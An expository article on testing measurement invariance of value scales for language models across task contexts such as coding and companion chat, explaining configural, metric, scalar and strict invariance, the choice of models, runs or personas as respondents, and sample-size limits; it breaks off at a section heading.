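# Testing measurement invariance of AI value scales across task contexts

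## What makes a value score comparable across contexts?

A test or questionnaire has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in the same way in every group or condition being compared. Psychologists and survey researchers developed the idea to compare people, for instance across countries or age groups. It now matters for artificial intelligence because researchers score large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on values such as honesty or benevolence, and one model does many kinds of work. A score from a coding job and a score from a chat with a lonely user are comparable only if the scale works the same way in both.

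A value scale is a set of items, each a single question, scenario or choice, whose answers combine into a score for one value. The task context is the kind of work the model is doing when it is given the items. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) produced such scores for 106 models. Each model answered a full set of items in every context in the design, which took about 31.8 million queries in total.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

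Much of this work borrows from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats values as mental representations of goals that people need to survive, coordinate with others and keep their groups going. His theory arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. Two dimensions organise the circle: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement (power, achievement) versus self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). A later version divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

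Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire consists of short descriptions of imaginary people, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", an item for conformity. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the 57-item revised version, which has three items for each of 19 values, to six language models. They averaged the three answers for each value and subtracted the average of all the answers in that session. Each score therefore measures a value's priority relative to the other values, and a model's general tendency to agree with the items does not raise it.

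*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) gave models a forced choice. It described a situation with two possible responses and asked which was closer to what the model would do or endorse, then swapped the order of the responses and asked again. In a situation about a divorce, the open-weight model GLM-4.7 picked the same response both times. A scale made of such items counts how often the model picks the response that represents a given value.

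The third form is the scored free answer. In the same divorce situation, with the options removed, GLM-4.7 had to state briefly what should be done and why. It recommended getting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources. A second program, the scorer, then turns this text into a score by labeling the values it expresses, so the score depends on the scorer as well as on the model.

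### Why researchers carry scores from one context to another

Laboratories cannot test a model in every task its users will give it, so they measure it in a few settings, often with bare questions and no surrounding task, and rely on the results elsewhere. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) define the deployment context as the high-level task a model is performing while it makes a value-dependent choice. They put the same questions to models inside a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script and a neutral prompt. The models' choices shifted with the task, and the researchers conclude that a safety result under one framing gives limited assurance in another.

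The theory of values gives a reason to think that comparing value scores across contexts makes sense. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter written for the European Social Survey, holds that values differ from norms and attitudes because they transcend particular situations. Honesty, for example, may matter at work, in sport, in politics, and with friends or strangers. The questionnaires name no context for this reason. If honesty in a language model were a value in this sense, one trait would lie behind its conduct in both coding and companionship. But Schwartz also says that people's priorities in a given situation vary around their general ones, and that researchers can reword the instructions to measure values at work or in the family. A difference in scores between contexts can therefore reflect a real difference in priorities.

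A change in scores can also come from the items. Schwartz describes a case from survey research on "materialist" and "post-materialist" values, in which materialists give priority to economic and physical security. A widely used four-item battery asked people to choose among goals for their country, one of which was fighting rising prices. Replacing that item with "creating more jobs" increased the number of people classified as materialists when unemployment was high and reduced it when inflation was high. A researcher who used only one of the two items while economic conditions changed would have reported a change in values, when much of the change in scores came from which economic problem the item mentioned.

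### One lower score, two explanations

Suppose a model gets a lower honesty score in companion chat than in coding. The model may be less honest in companion chat, or it may be just as honest but the test items may work differently there. For example, telling a grieving user that their plan has a flaw also takes tact, which is hardly needed to point out a flaw in a stranger's code.

A simple equation separates the two possibilities. For one item,

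x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the observed answer, such as a rating from 1 to 6. The latent trait η (eta) is the unobserved quantity that the scale is meant to measure, in this case honesty. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the expected answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. An item with a loading near zero carries almost no information about honesty. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer when the trait is zero. The residual ε (epsilon) is everything else that pushes the answer up or down, and it averages zero. This is the one-factor model, where "factor" means a latent trait. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply the same model to language models in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They use different letters and give the loading as the covariance of answer and trait divided by the variance of the trait.

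Averaging over all respondents in a context removes the residual:

average answer = τ + λ × (average trait)

A researcher observes only the left-hand side. If the average answer falls from one context to the next, the trait may have fallen, or the intercept or the loading may have changed. A single item isn't enough to tell which, but several items together can help. The table gives invented numbers for a three-item honesty scale. In coding, the model's trait level is 0.5 and every intercept is 4.0. The last two columns show companion chat under two assumptions.

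| Item | Loading | Coding | Chat: trait falls to −0.25 | Chat: first item's intercept falls to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out a flaw in the user's plan | 0.8 | 4.40 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Admits its own mistake | 0.6 | 4.30 | 3.85 | 4.30 |
| Declines to invent a source | 0.4 | 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.20 |
| Scale average | | 4.30 | 3.85 | 4.10 |

A real loss of honesty and a change in the first item's intercept can lower that item by the same amount, and both lower the scale score. But a real loss of honesty lowers all three items, each in proportion to its loading, whereas the intercept change leaves the other two where they were. Tests of invariance rely on this difference, so they would fail if every intercept shifted in proportion to its item's loading. The answers would then look exactly as they would after a change in the trait, and no analysis of those answers could distinguish the two.

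Loadings can change too. Suppose the first item's loading fell from 0.8 in coding to 0.2 in chat, because models answer gently in chat regardless of how honest they are. Two models with trait levels of 0.5 and −0.5 would differ by 0.8 points on that item in coding but only 0.2 in chat. The raw answers would make the models look more alike in chat, even though their honesty hadn't changed.

### Meredith's definition

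The standard general definition comes from the psychologist William Meredith. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, credits it to earlier work by Mellenbergh. In the notation used here, with g for the group or context, it reads

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

F is the distribution of the answers, or how probable each answer is, and the vertical bar means "given". If the scale is invariant, then among respondents with the same level of the trait, knowing which context an answer came from doesn't help predict the answer. Context may still affect answers, but only through the trait. For example, a model that really is less honest in companion chat will correctly score lower there on an invariant scale.

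Comparable scores therefore need not be equal. In *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022) warn against confusing the two. Equal scores don't prove anything by themselves either, because a shift in the items can cancel a true difference and make two averages equal.

Meredith had traits such as sex, age and ethnicity in mind for the grouping variable g, though he adds that its exact nature does not matter. Wu, Li and Zumbo extend the list of groups to interventions and to the same respondents at different times, which is similar to comparing one model across different tasks. It is harder to decide what should count as a respondent with models than with people, because a single model can supply any number of runs.

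The definition of measurement invariance covers the spread of the answers as well as their average. Meredith uses hiring to explain why. If scores vary more in one group, equally qualified applicants have different chances of selection depending on their group. Similarly, if a model had to clear a fixed honesty threshold and its answers varied more in one context, its chance of passing would differ there even if its honesty and expected score were the same.

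Invariance is also specific to the groups compared. Meredith notes that a test that is invariant between women and men may not be invariant once the researcher also divides them by age. Similarly, a scale that is invariant between coding and chat could still differ between chat with a customer and chat with a bereaved teenager.

### Reliability and robustness are different properties

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across repetitions. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to language models, treat it as a separate requirement from invariance. An experiment from *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) shows why. Anthropic's model Opus had to choose between two options labelled A and B, and it answered B in 20 draws out of 20. With the options swapped, it again answered B in 20 out of 20. The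 answers were consistent, but they depended on the label rather than the value on offer. Averaged over both orders, the model's preference was exactly 0.50, the same score a truly balanced model would get. If a habit like this appeared in one task context but not in another, the score would change with no change in the trait.

Robustness to paraphrase is the check that AI researchers run most often. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five language models each rewrite the prompts for a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and for a set of scenario decisions. Wording affected the questionnaire scores moderately and the scenario decisions very little. The study also repeated the scenarios at two other settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Such checks are useful for identifying unreliable scales, but they all leave the task unchanged. Trhlik and colleagues criticize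 earlier work on model preferences for the same limitation, since it varied phrasing, option order and unrelated text before the question, but never the model's task. A scale could give stable scores across fifty paraphrases in coding and across fifty in companion chat, yet have different intercepts in the two contexts.

It is not always clear whether a changed prompt is a rewording or a new context. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) added minimal context to a pronoun-choice task and found large, systematic shifts in the models' choices, even though the added context in theory carried no information about the answer. "Contextual invariance" in their title means that the output itself stays stable. Measurement invariance is less strict in one respect, because it allows outputs to change as long as a change in the trait causes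 them to.

### Where invariance testing came from

Invariance testing grew out of factor analysis, a family of methods that infers latent traits from correlations between answers. Leitgöb and colleagues trace two early lines of work. Some researchers studied how selecting a subpopulation changes the factors an analyst finds. Others rotated the factors of different groups to match as closely as possible, but didn't test whether the factors were in fact the same. In 1971 the Swedish statistician Karl Jöreskog introduced a way to test this. The analyst specifies in advance which items reflect which trait, then fits the model to several groups at once. His method is still the main tool for testing invariance.

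Meredith presented his definition in 1993 as president of the Psychometric Society, together with an example that bothered him. He had scores from 86 women and 71 men in their early fifties on 12 cognitive tests. A simple model fitted the scores well, but only if some tests had different intercepts and residual variances for the two sexes. He thought the difference on a test of general information was almost surely due to the men's greater education, so part of the gap in scores on that test did not come from the abilities in the model. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) examined whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable. They used both factor analysis and item response theory, which models the probability of each answer to each item.

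Invariance testing spread more slowly than the theory behind it. A 2014 review that Leitgöb and colleagues cite found that few social scientists who compared groups had tested for invariance first, and that sociologists and political scientists were especially lax. Researchers who do test for it usually work up to Meredith's full condition in steps, checking first whether the same items reflect the same trait in every group, then whether the loadings match, and then whether the intercepts match.

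## What does each level of invariance allow one to compare?

Researchers distinguish four levels of measurement invariance: configural, metric, scalar and strict. Each level keeps the requirements of the level before it and adds one more. In the one-factor equation, every item has its own intercept, loading and residual in each context g:

x = τ_g + λ_g η + ε_g

The table lists what must be equal for every item and which comparisons between contexts this allows. It largely follows the summary by Leitgöb and colleagues.

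| Level | Equal in every context | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | None in numbers, but the items reflect a common trait in each context |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings λ | Differences between respondents, and how the trait varies with other traits |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts τ | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the variance of the residuals ε | How precisely raw scores reflect the trait |

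A four-item honesty scale can illustrate all of this. Call the contexts A and B, where A might be a coding job and B a companion chat. In A the items have loadings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and every intercept is 3.0. The scale score is the average of the four answers. The loadings average 0.85 and the residuals average zero, so the expected score is

score in A = 3.0 + 0.85η

### The same items, the same trait

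Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in every context, though their loadings and intercepts may differ. For the honesty scale, a single trait must explain why the four answers rise and fall together in both A and B. The scale would fail if, in companion chat, two items reflected the model's honesty and the other two reflected its readiness to comfort the user. The average of the four answers would then mix two traits. Researchers cannot compare scale scores between groups in such cases, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, an evaluation of an eight-item health questionnaire.

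*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reports a failure of this kind between people and the language models of that time. The study used a personality questionnaire whose items sort cleanly into five factors in human samples. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered it as many different personas, the five factors did not appear.

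Configural invariance is not enough to compare scores, because the loadings and intercepts can still take any value. A score of 3.0 corresponds to a trait level of zero in A, but in B it could correspond to almost any level. No level of invariance proves that the trait is honesty. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance and Updating the Practice of Multi-group*, distinguish a latent variable, which an analyst computes from answers, from a construct, which gets its meaning from theory. Four items that all measured deference to the user could satisfy every level of invariance even if the scale were labeled honesty.

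### When only an intercept changes

Suppose now that the fourth item has an intercept of 2.2 in B instead of 3.0, and nothing else differs. The average intercept falls to 2.8:

score in B = 2.8 + 0.85η

Every model now scores 0.2 lower in B than in A, even if its honesty is exactly the same. A researcher who took the scores at face value would report a loss of honesty of about 0.24 units (0.2 divided by 0.85). In general, with a bar for the average over items,

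mean score in A − mean score in B = (τ̄_A − τ̄_B) + λ̄ × (mean trait in A − mean trait in B)

Comparing means requires scalar invariance because it makes the difference in intercepts zero, leaving only the part of the mean difference that comes from the trait.

The loadings still match in this example, so the scale has metric invariance, and comparisons of differences survive. For two models P and Q in the same context,

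score of P − score of Q = λ̄ × (η_P − η_Q)

The intercepts cancel, so if P is one unit more honest than Q, their expected scores differ by 0.85 in both A and B. Similarly, a rise of ten degrees Celsius is also a rise of ten kelvins, even though the two scales have different zero points and so a reading of 20 means a different temperature on each.

In practice, intercepts often differ even when loadings match. Wu and colleagues used scores from a 1999 international mathematics test to compare eighth-grade students in seven countries, two countries at a time. All 21 pairs satisfied configural invariance and 19 satisfied metric invariance, but only seven satisfied scalar invariance. All seven were pairs that the researchers considered culturally similar, such as Australia and New Zealand. Canada and Korea satisfied metric invariance but had different intercepts, so a gap in their average scores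 could have come from the test itself. Many researchers would have missed this because they don't test intercepts. In a review of applied psychology that Wu and colleagues cite, 99% of the studies had examined loadings and only 12% had examined intercepts.

Unequal intercepts can reverse the ranking of two groups. Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers*, surveyed 5,857 people in ten countries who do small paid tasks online. The questionnaire had three items for each of six kinds of motivation. Loadings matched across countries, but full scalar invariance failed, so the researchers let five of the 18 intercepts differ by country. For social motivation, such as working because other people want you to, Mexican workers averaged 2.76 on the raw seven-point scale and Russian workers 2.67. With the unequal intercepts in the model, the estimated trait means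 were 2.35 for Mexico and 2.60 for Russia. Posch and colleagues therefore advise comparing the estimated means instead of the raw averages.

*Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a closer parallel to one model in two task contexts. Lommen and colleagues studied soldiers who reported symptoms of posttraumatic stress before and after traumatic events in Afghanistan or Iraq. The questionnaire's thresholds, which are the equivalent of intercepts for ordered-category answers, had changed between the two occasions. This made it virtually impossible to compare the scores, even though the soldiers and the questions were the same. Lommen and colleagues recommended treating the two sets of scores as measures of separate constructs.

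### When a loading changes too

Now let the first item's loading also drop in B, from 1.0 to 0.6. The loadings in B then average 0.75:

score in B = 2.8 + 0.75η

The gap between the contexts is now 0.2 + 0.1η, so it depends on how honest the model is.

| Trait level | Score in A | Score in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.15 | 2.05 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 0.2 |
| +1 | 3.85 | 3.55 | 0.3 |

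When only the intercept differed, a researcher who knew the size of the shift could correct for it by adding 0.2 to every score from B. Now no single constant would correct every score. Adding 0.2 would make the score too high for a model with a trait level of −1 and too low for a model with a trait level of +1.

Scores from different contexts can also put two models in the wrong order. A model with a trait level of 0.2 scores 2.95 in B, while a less honest model with a trait level of 0 scores 3.00 in A. The changed intercept alone would cause this reversal, since the more honest model would score 2.97 in B with the original loadings. The changed loading lowers its score further, to 2.95.

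Differences between scores could still be compared across contexts when only the intercept changed, but not when the loading changes. If P has a trait level of 1 and Q a trait level of 0, P scores 0.85 higher than Q in A but only 0.75 higher in B. Wu and colleagues give a more extreme example, an invented mathematics item with a loading of 1.0 in the United States and 0.5 in Japan, and an intercept of zero in both. A score of 2 on that item corresponds to a trait level of 2 for an American student and 4 for a Japanese student.

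Metric invariance requires each loading to match across contexts, which is stricter than requiring the average loading to match. If the first loading fell by 0.4 and the second rose by 0.4, the average would still be 0.85 and the formula for the expected score would not change. Total scores would still be comparable, but only because the two changes happened to cancel, and only while the researcher kept the same four items.

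### Does measurement error have to match?

Strict invariance also requires each item's residual to have the same variance in every context. Researchers disagree about whether it is necessary. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, it has no direct consequences for comparing trait means or associations between traits, so most applied studies don't test for it. The algebra supports their claim as long as the residuals are pure noise, because noise averages out of an expected score.

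Wu and colleagues, following Deshon and Lubke and Dolan, argue that residuals can contain not only noise but also systematic influences that the model leaves out, such as a poor translation or a topic missing from one country's curriculum. If residual variances differ between groups, one of these influences may be operating differently in each, and it may be raising or lowering answers as well as spreading them out. In their data, testing for strict invariance made no difference, since all seven pairs of countries that had scalar invariance also had strict invariance. They call this a fortunate coincidence that researchers can't count on when items are weaker or the model is less certain. That is a good reason to run the test, but their results don't show that omitting it leads to wrong comparisons of trait means.

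Measurement error matters more directly when someone makes a decision from a single score, as in Meredith's example of hiring. Suppose that all loadings and intercepts match, and that the items' residuals are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 0.16 in A and 0.64 in B. For a model with a trait level of zero, the average of four answers has an expected value of 3.0 in both contexts, but its standard deviation is 0.2 in A and 0.4 in B. With a pass mark of 2.8, the model would pass about 84% of the time in A but only 69% in B. A higher temperature setting in B might be enough to cause such a difference. *An essay on measurement and factorial invariance* similarly concludes that most applications that aim at fairness require strict invariance, while basic research may need it less.

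### Three claims about honesty

How much invariance a claim needs depends on which scores it compares. "Model P is more honest than model Q in both contexts" compares the two models within each context, not scores from A with scores from B. If the fourth item's intercept is 0.8 lower in B for every model, every score there falls by 0.2 and the ranking stays the same. The change in the first loading also preserves the ranking, because the average loading is still positive and a more honest model still has a higher expected score. The claim therefore requires the items to reflect honesty in both contexts, but their intercepts and loadings can differ between contexts. Claiming that P leads by the same amount in both contexts would require metric invariance.

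This holds only if the shift is the same for all models. Suppose the fourth intercept fell to 2.2 in B for P but stayed at 3.0 for Q, perhaps because P's developer had trained it to word bad news more gently. With the original loadings, P would score 2.97 at a trait level of 0.2 and Q would score 3.00 at a trait level of 0, so the less honest model would rank higher. Ranking models within one context therefore requires invariance across models, though not across contexts.

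The claim "This model is less honest in B" compares a score from A with a score from B, so it needs scalar invariance. The claim that one model's honesty fell more than another's needs less. Suppose P's score falls by 0.5 between A and B while Q's falls by 0.2. If the loadings match and any shift in intercepts is common to both models, that shift cancels when one fall is subtracted from the other. The remaining 0.3 means that P lost about 0.35 units more honesty than Q, but it doesn't show whether Q lost any.

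"Honesty and caution go together in both contexts" is a claim about how two traits vary across models. Intercepts drop out again, because adding a constant to every score doesn't affect how scores vary together. With a second scale for caution, and residuals that are unrelated between the two scales,

covariance of scores = λ̄_honesty × λ̄_caution × covariance of traits

If both average loadings are positive, the scores covary in the same direction as the traits, so a researcher can check without metric invariance whether the traits are positively related in each context. This depends on the condition about residuals, because a model that tends to choose high ratings whatever the item says will score high on both scales. Differences between models in that tendency can create a positive covariance between the scores even when the traits are unrelated.

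A researcher needs metric invariance to claim that the relationship is equally strong in both contexts. When the first honesty loading drops to 0.6, the covariance of the scores falls by 12% even if the traits are related exactly as before. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* treats metric invariance as necessary and sufficient for comparing correlations between factors. Leitgöb and colleagues list only unstandardized associations, such as covariances, as comparable at this level. A correlation also depends on how much respondents differ, so if models varied less in honesty in B, the correlation could fall there even though each unit of honesty still went with the same amount of caution.

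Correlations between raw scores also depend on measurement error. Suppose honesty and caution correlate at 0.5 in both contexts, honesty has a standard deviation of 0.5 across models, and the caution scale has no error. With the original loadings and the residual variances from the pass-mark example, the raw scores would correlate at about 0.45 in A and 0.36 in B. A factor model can avoid this problem if its assumptions hold, because it separates the residuals from the traits when estimating the correlation between the traits.

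## What counts as a respondent when the test-takers are models?

Factor analysis estimates loadings from the way answers vary together across respondents. In the one-factor model, if the residuals of items i and j are unrelated,

covariance of answers i and j = λ_i × λ_j × variance of the trait

In a human survey, each row of data is a person. With language models, a row can be a model, one run of a model, or a model playing a persona, and the factors mean something different in each case. The researcher has to decide which of these will supply the variation in the trait, because if every respondent is equally honest, for example, the variance of honesty is zero, all the covariances are zero, and the data contain no information about the loadings.

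| Each row of data is | Rows differ because of | A factor describes |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | Training and design | How models differ from one another |
| One run of the same model | Random sampling of the output | How one model's answers fluctuate together |
| The same model with a different persona | The description in the prompt | How the model links traits in the characters it plays |

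### Models, runs and personas

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) treated each of 56 models as one respondent and set the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise. They measured each model in its default state because users mostly encounter that state, though they call it an open question what an individual model is. Such data suit claims such as "model P is more honest than model Q".

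Repeating the questionnaire makes each model's scores more precise but doesn't add respondents. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each of 25 models a 300-question questionnaire 30 times, asking about habits such as refusing harmless requests. The factor analysis used half of the runs at a time, which gave 375 rows, or 15 per model. Contreras weighted each row by 1/15 so that every model counted once, and reported an effective sample size of 25.

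Runs can also be the respondents. Rozen and colleagues did this with six models, analysing each one separately, with 300 runs per prompt. They presented all 57 items in a single session, which matters because items can vary together across runs only if they share something, such as a conversation or a persona. Contreras asked each item in a fresh conversation, so a model's answers to two items in the same run had no connection. Within any one model, such answers are uncorrelated except by chance.

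Rozen and colleagues tested models with plain instructions and found that their answers varied little from run to run and were inconsistent across items for the same value. They then told each model to answer as a person with a particular priority, such as protecting nature. They mapped the 19 values, with strongly correlated values close together, and summed the squared distances from a map based on human data. At temperature zero, GPT-4's total fell from 0.92 with plain instructions to 0.23 with the value prompts, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's fell from 0.87 to 0.11.

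In the plain runs, the models' default answers didn't have the human value structure, but with value prompts the models could reproduce how values go together in people. When a prompt named one value, most models also gave high scores to its neighbours on Schwartz's circle and low scores to distant values. In this design the researcher creates the variation by choosing the prompts, so the estimated variance of a trait depends on which personas the researcher includes.

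Digital twins are a more elaborate version of the persona design. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models detailed profiles of real survey participants and asked them to answer as those people. They compared the twins with humans using a network method that has its own equivalent of equal loadings. On one personality questionnaire, no set of twins met that condition, and more than half of the items differed. On another, every set met it partially. Both results concern how accurately a model portrays people. Even a perfect match would not show that the model has values of its own, or that a scale measures them the same way in coding and companion chat.

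Zhang and Ma also compared each model's answers across different amounts of profile information. The items mostly kept their grouping into five personality traits, except in gpt-oss-120b. A researcher could use the same design to compare task contexts by giving one model the same personas in a coding job and in a chat. The results would apply to the personas, and a separate argument would be needed to extend them to the model's default behaviour.

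### Differences between models and changes within one

A factor structure found between models need not hold within any of them. Suppose three models average 2, 3 and 4 on one honesty item and the same on a second. Each model answers both items in two runs. In one run, it answers half a point above its average on the first item and half a point below on the second. In the other run, it does the reverse.

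| Model | First run: items 1 and 2 | Second run: items 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Q | 3.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| R | 4.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 4.5 |

The models' averages correlate perfectly across the two items, so a single trait seems to explain both, but within each model the correlation is −1. Pooling all six rows gives a correlation of about 0.45, which describes neither the differences between models nor the changes within one. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) and Molenaar (2004) likewise argued that a statistical model of how people differ need not describe what happens within any one person.

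Contreras found five factors, and their loadings barely changed when each model's runs were replaced with their average. The factors therefore describe differences between the 25 models. They don't show whether one model's caution and deference would rise together if its task changed.

The choice of respondent affects which comparisons a successful invariance test supports. Suppose 50 models answer an honesty scale in coding and in chat, and one item's intercept is 0.8 lower in chat for one of them. The average intercept across the models falls by only 0.016, which no test would detect. The scale could pass, and a researcher could fairly compare the 50 models' average honesty in the two contexts, but the comparison would be wrong for that one model. A claim about a single model's change therefore needs either the extra assumption that the items work for it as they do for the other models,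 or separate evidence from that model's own runs or personas.

### The same models answer in every context

Ordinary multigroup analysis assumes that the groups are independent, as when a study compares men and women. This assumption fails when the same models answer in every task context. A model that is unusually honest in coding is probably also more honest than most in chat, and a model that interprets an item unusually in one context may do so in the other.

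Testing the same models in both contexts can make comparisons more precise. Suppose 50 models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each context and correlate at 0.8 across contexts. The standard error of the difference in means is about 0.045, compared with 0.10 for two separate sets of 50 models. A difference of 0.15 is then more than three standard errors from zero, but researchers who wrongly assumed independence would calculate only 1.5 standard errors and probably dismiss the difference. A repeated-measures factor model accounts for the overlap by treating each item in each context as a separate variable, which greatly increases the number of variables.

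### Models from one family are not independent

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods. Meyer and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model as separate respondents because each is trained separately. That is a reasonable definition, but separately trained models can still resemble one another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample of these studies, with 192 models, 36 of which come from Alibaba's Qwen family.

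A formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the cost. If every family has m members whose scores correlate at ρ, the effective sample size for estimating an average is

effective sample = number of models / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 192 models in 16 families of 12, a within-family correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to about 91, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to about 30.

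Models are more strongly correlated in some families than in others. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine models in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly overlapping profiles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Lite version were clearly different. Keeping only one model per developer would therefore discard some useful variation, but counting every model as an independent respondent would overstate the evidence.

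One check is to repeat the analysis with each model family left out in turn. Contreras did this and compared the loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two factors have proportional loadings. Researchers usually treat values above 0.95 as showing that two factors are equivalent. Most factors stayed similar, but the coefficient for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. It had been 0.961 when Contreras compared the first 15 runs with the last 15. Both halves used the same 25 models, so that comparison could show that the factor was stable across runs but not that it would appear in other models.

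### How many items and contexts can the data support?

Suppose a researcher gives 192 models a 40-item questionnaire in five task contexts. The repeated-measures layout has 40 × 5 = 200 variables, with 20,100 distinct variances and covariances. The sample covariance matrix has a rank of at most 191, because estimating the means uses up one dimension. At least nine independent combinations of the variables therefore appear to have no variance, only because there are too few models. Standard maximum-likelihood factor analysis can't be used because it requires an invertible matrix, and this one isn't.

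More runs of the same 192 models would not fix this for a between-model analysis. Collecting just enough models to reach full rank would not fix it either, since many of the covariances would still be very imprecise. Missing data make the problem worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete scores for only 134 of their models, and they made factor analysis manageable by first reducing each of eight safety benchmarks to one score per model. That reduction isn't possible in invariance testing, which has to compare the loadings and intercepts of individual items.

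The simplest remedy is to use short scales and compare few contexts at a time. Four items in two contexts make eight variables, with 36 variances and covariances. A researcher with five contexts could compare coding with each of the other four, which takes four tests, or compare every pair, which takes ten and increases the risk of a false positive. However, four items cover less of what people mean by honesty than 40 do.

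Regularisation, which penalises extreme estimates, can also help. A Bayesian analysis does this through priors, which are assumptions set in advance about which values are plausible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the benefit by splitting their models into random halves. They used one half to choose the 25 items with the highest discrimination (the item response counterpart of a loading) and the other half to re-estimate the discrimination of those items. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination without priors and 68% with them.

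In an invariance test, a strong prior that loadings are equal across contexts will produce nearly equal estimates when the data are weak, even if the true loadings differ. The researcher should repeat the analysis with weaker priors and report the remaining uncertainty, so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for evidence of invariance.

Personas provide more rows of data but don't guarantee a usable factor model. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 AI models answer as each of 100 Lithuanian employees. They planned an invariance check but left it out of their scoring because the confirmatory factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter subscales. Simpler exploratory analyses of an 18-item work-performance questionnaire also failed for seven of the 37 AI models.

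Comparisons between contexts also need a baseline for random variation between samples. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) split a human sample into random halves, ran the same factor analysis on both, and found that the correlations between factors differed by about 0.2. A researcher comparing coding with chat could split the data within each context the same way, and treat a difference between contexts as meaningful only if it exceeded the differences between halves.

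### When the answers barely vary

Sometimes a model gives almost the same answer every time. Rozen and colleagues found that with plain instructions and a temperature of zero, Gemma 2 27B's answers had no variance on some values. They could not compute correlations involving those values, because a correlation divides by the standard deviations of both variables, and at least one of them was zero.

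Raising the temperature creates variance, but factor analysis needs items that vary together, and they won't if the temperature only adds independent noise to each answer. In the same study, raising the temperature to 0.7 moved Llama 3.1 8B's value map closer to the human one (the distance fell from 0.80 to 0.57), moved Gemma 2 9B's further away (from 0.42 to 0.82), and barely changed GPT-4's.

Better items may help more. Contreras avoided words such as "always" and "never" because they produce uniform answers, and used a five-point scale at a temperature of 1.0. Every model varied its answers to every item. Contreras had also decided in advance to exclude any model that gave the same answer every time to more than 60% of items.

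Models that give the same answer to every item, as five of the 56 models in Meyer and colleagues' study did, cause a different problem. If one model always answers 2 and another always answers 4, responses to each item still vary across models, and they rise and fall together regardless of the items' content. Factor analysis can then produce a strong factor that has nothing to do with the trait.

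Personas may restore variation but not the distinctions between traits. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that simulated employees used a narrower range of the scale than real ones (a within-respondent standard deviation of 0.79, against 1.19). Their answers were also too coherent, with an average of 67% of subscale pairs too closely related to count as separate traits by a standard criterion, compared with 33% in the human data. One explanation, which the researchers suggest but did not test, is that models reduce a detailed persona to a single general impression, such as "hardworking", and answer everything accordingly.

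Zhang and Ma argue that such compression makes scalar and strict invariance very hard to achieve. Whether it does depends on what is compressed. If a model pulls every answer towards the middle of the scale, items with high or low intercepts move more than the others, and scalar invariance fails. But if respondents differ less in the trait, the loadings and intercepts can stay the same, because invariance doesn't require the trait to vary equally in every context.

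An item can also lose its variance in only one context. Suppose models' ratings on an item about admitting mistakes vary in coding, but every model gives the top rating in chat. The item's loading in chat can't be estimated, so no test can show whether it matches the loading in coding. The models may all be more honest in chat, or the item may be too easy there to separate them. Researchers often delete items without variance, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did before fitting their statistical models. When they compare contexts, they should also report which items they deleted and where the variance disappeared, because context may affect those items most.

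## How is a multigroup factor analysis run across task contexts?

Once the answers vary in every context, a researcher can fit one factor model to all the contexts together. The researcher then constrains one set of parameters after another to be equal across contexts, checking each time how much worse the model fits. Most published tests compare groups of people, but *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues) also lists experimental conditions among the comparisons that need invariance, and a task assigned to a language model is an experimental condition.

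### Writing the items and giving the trait a unit

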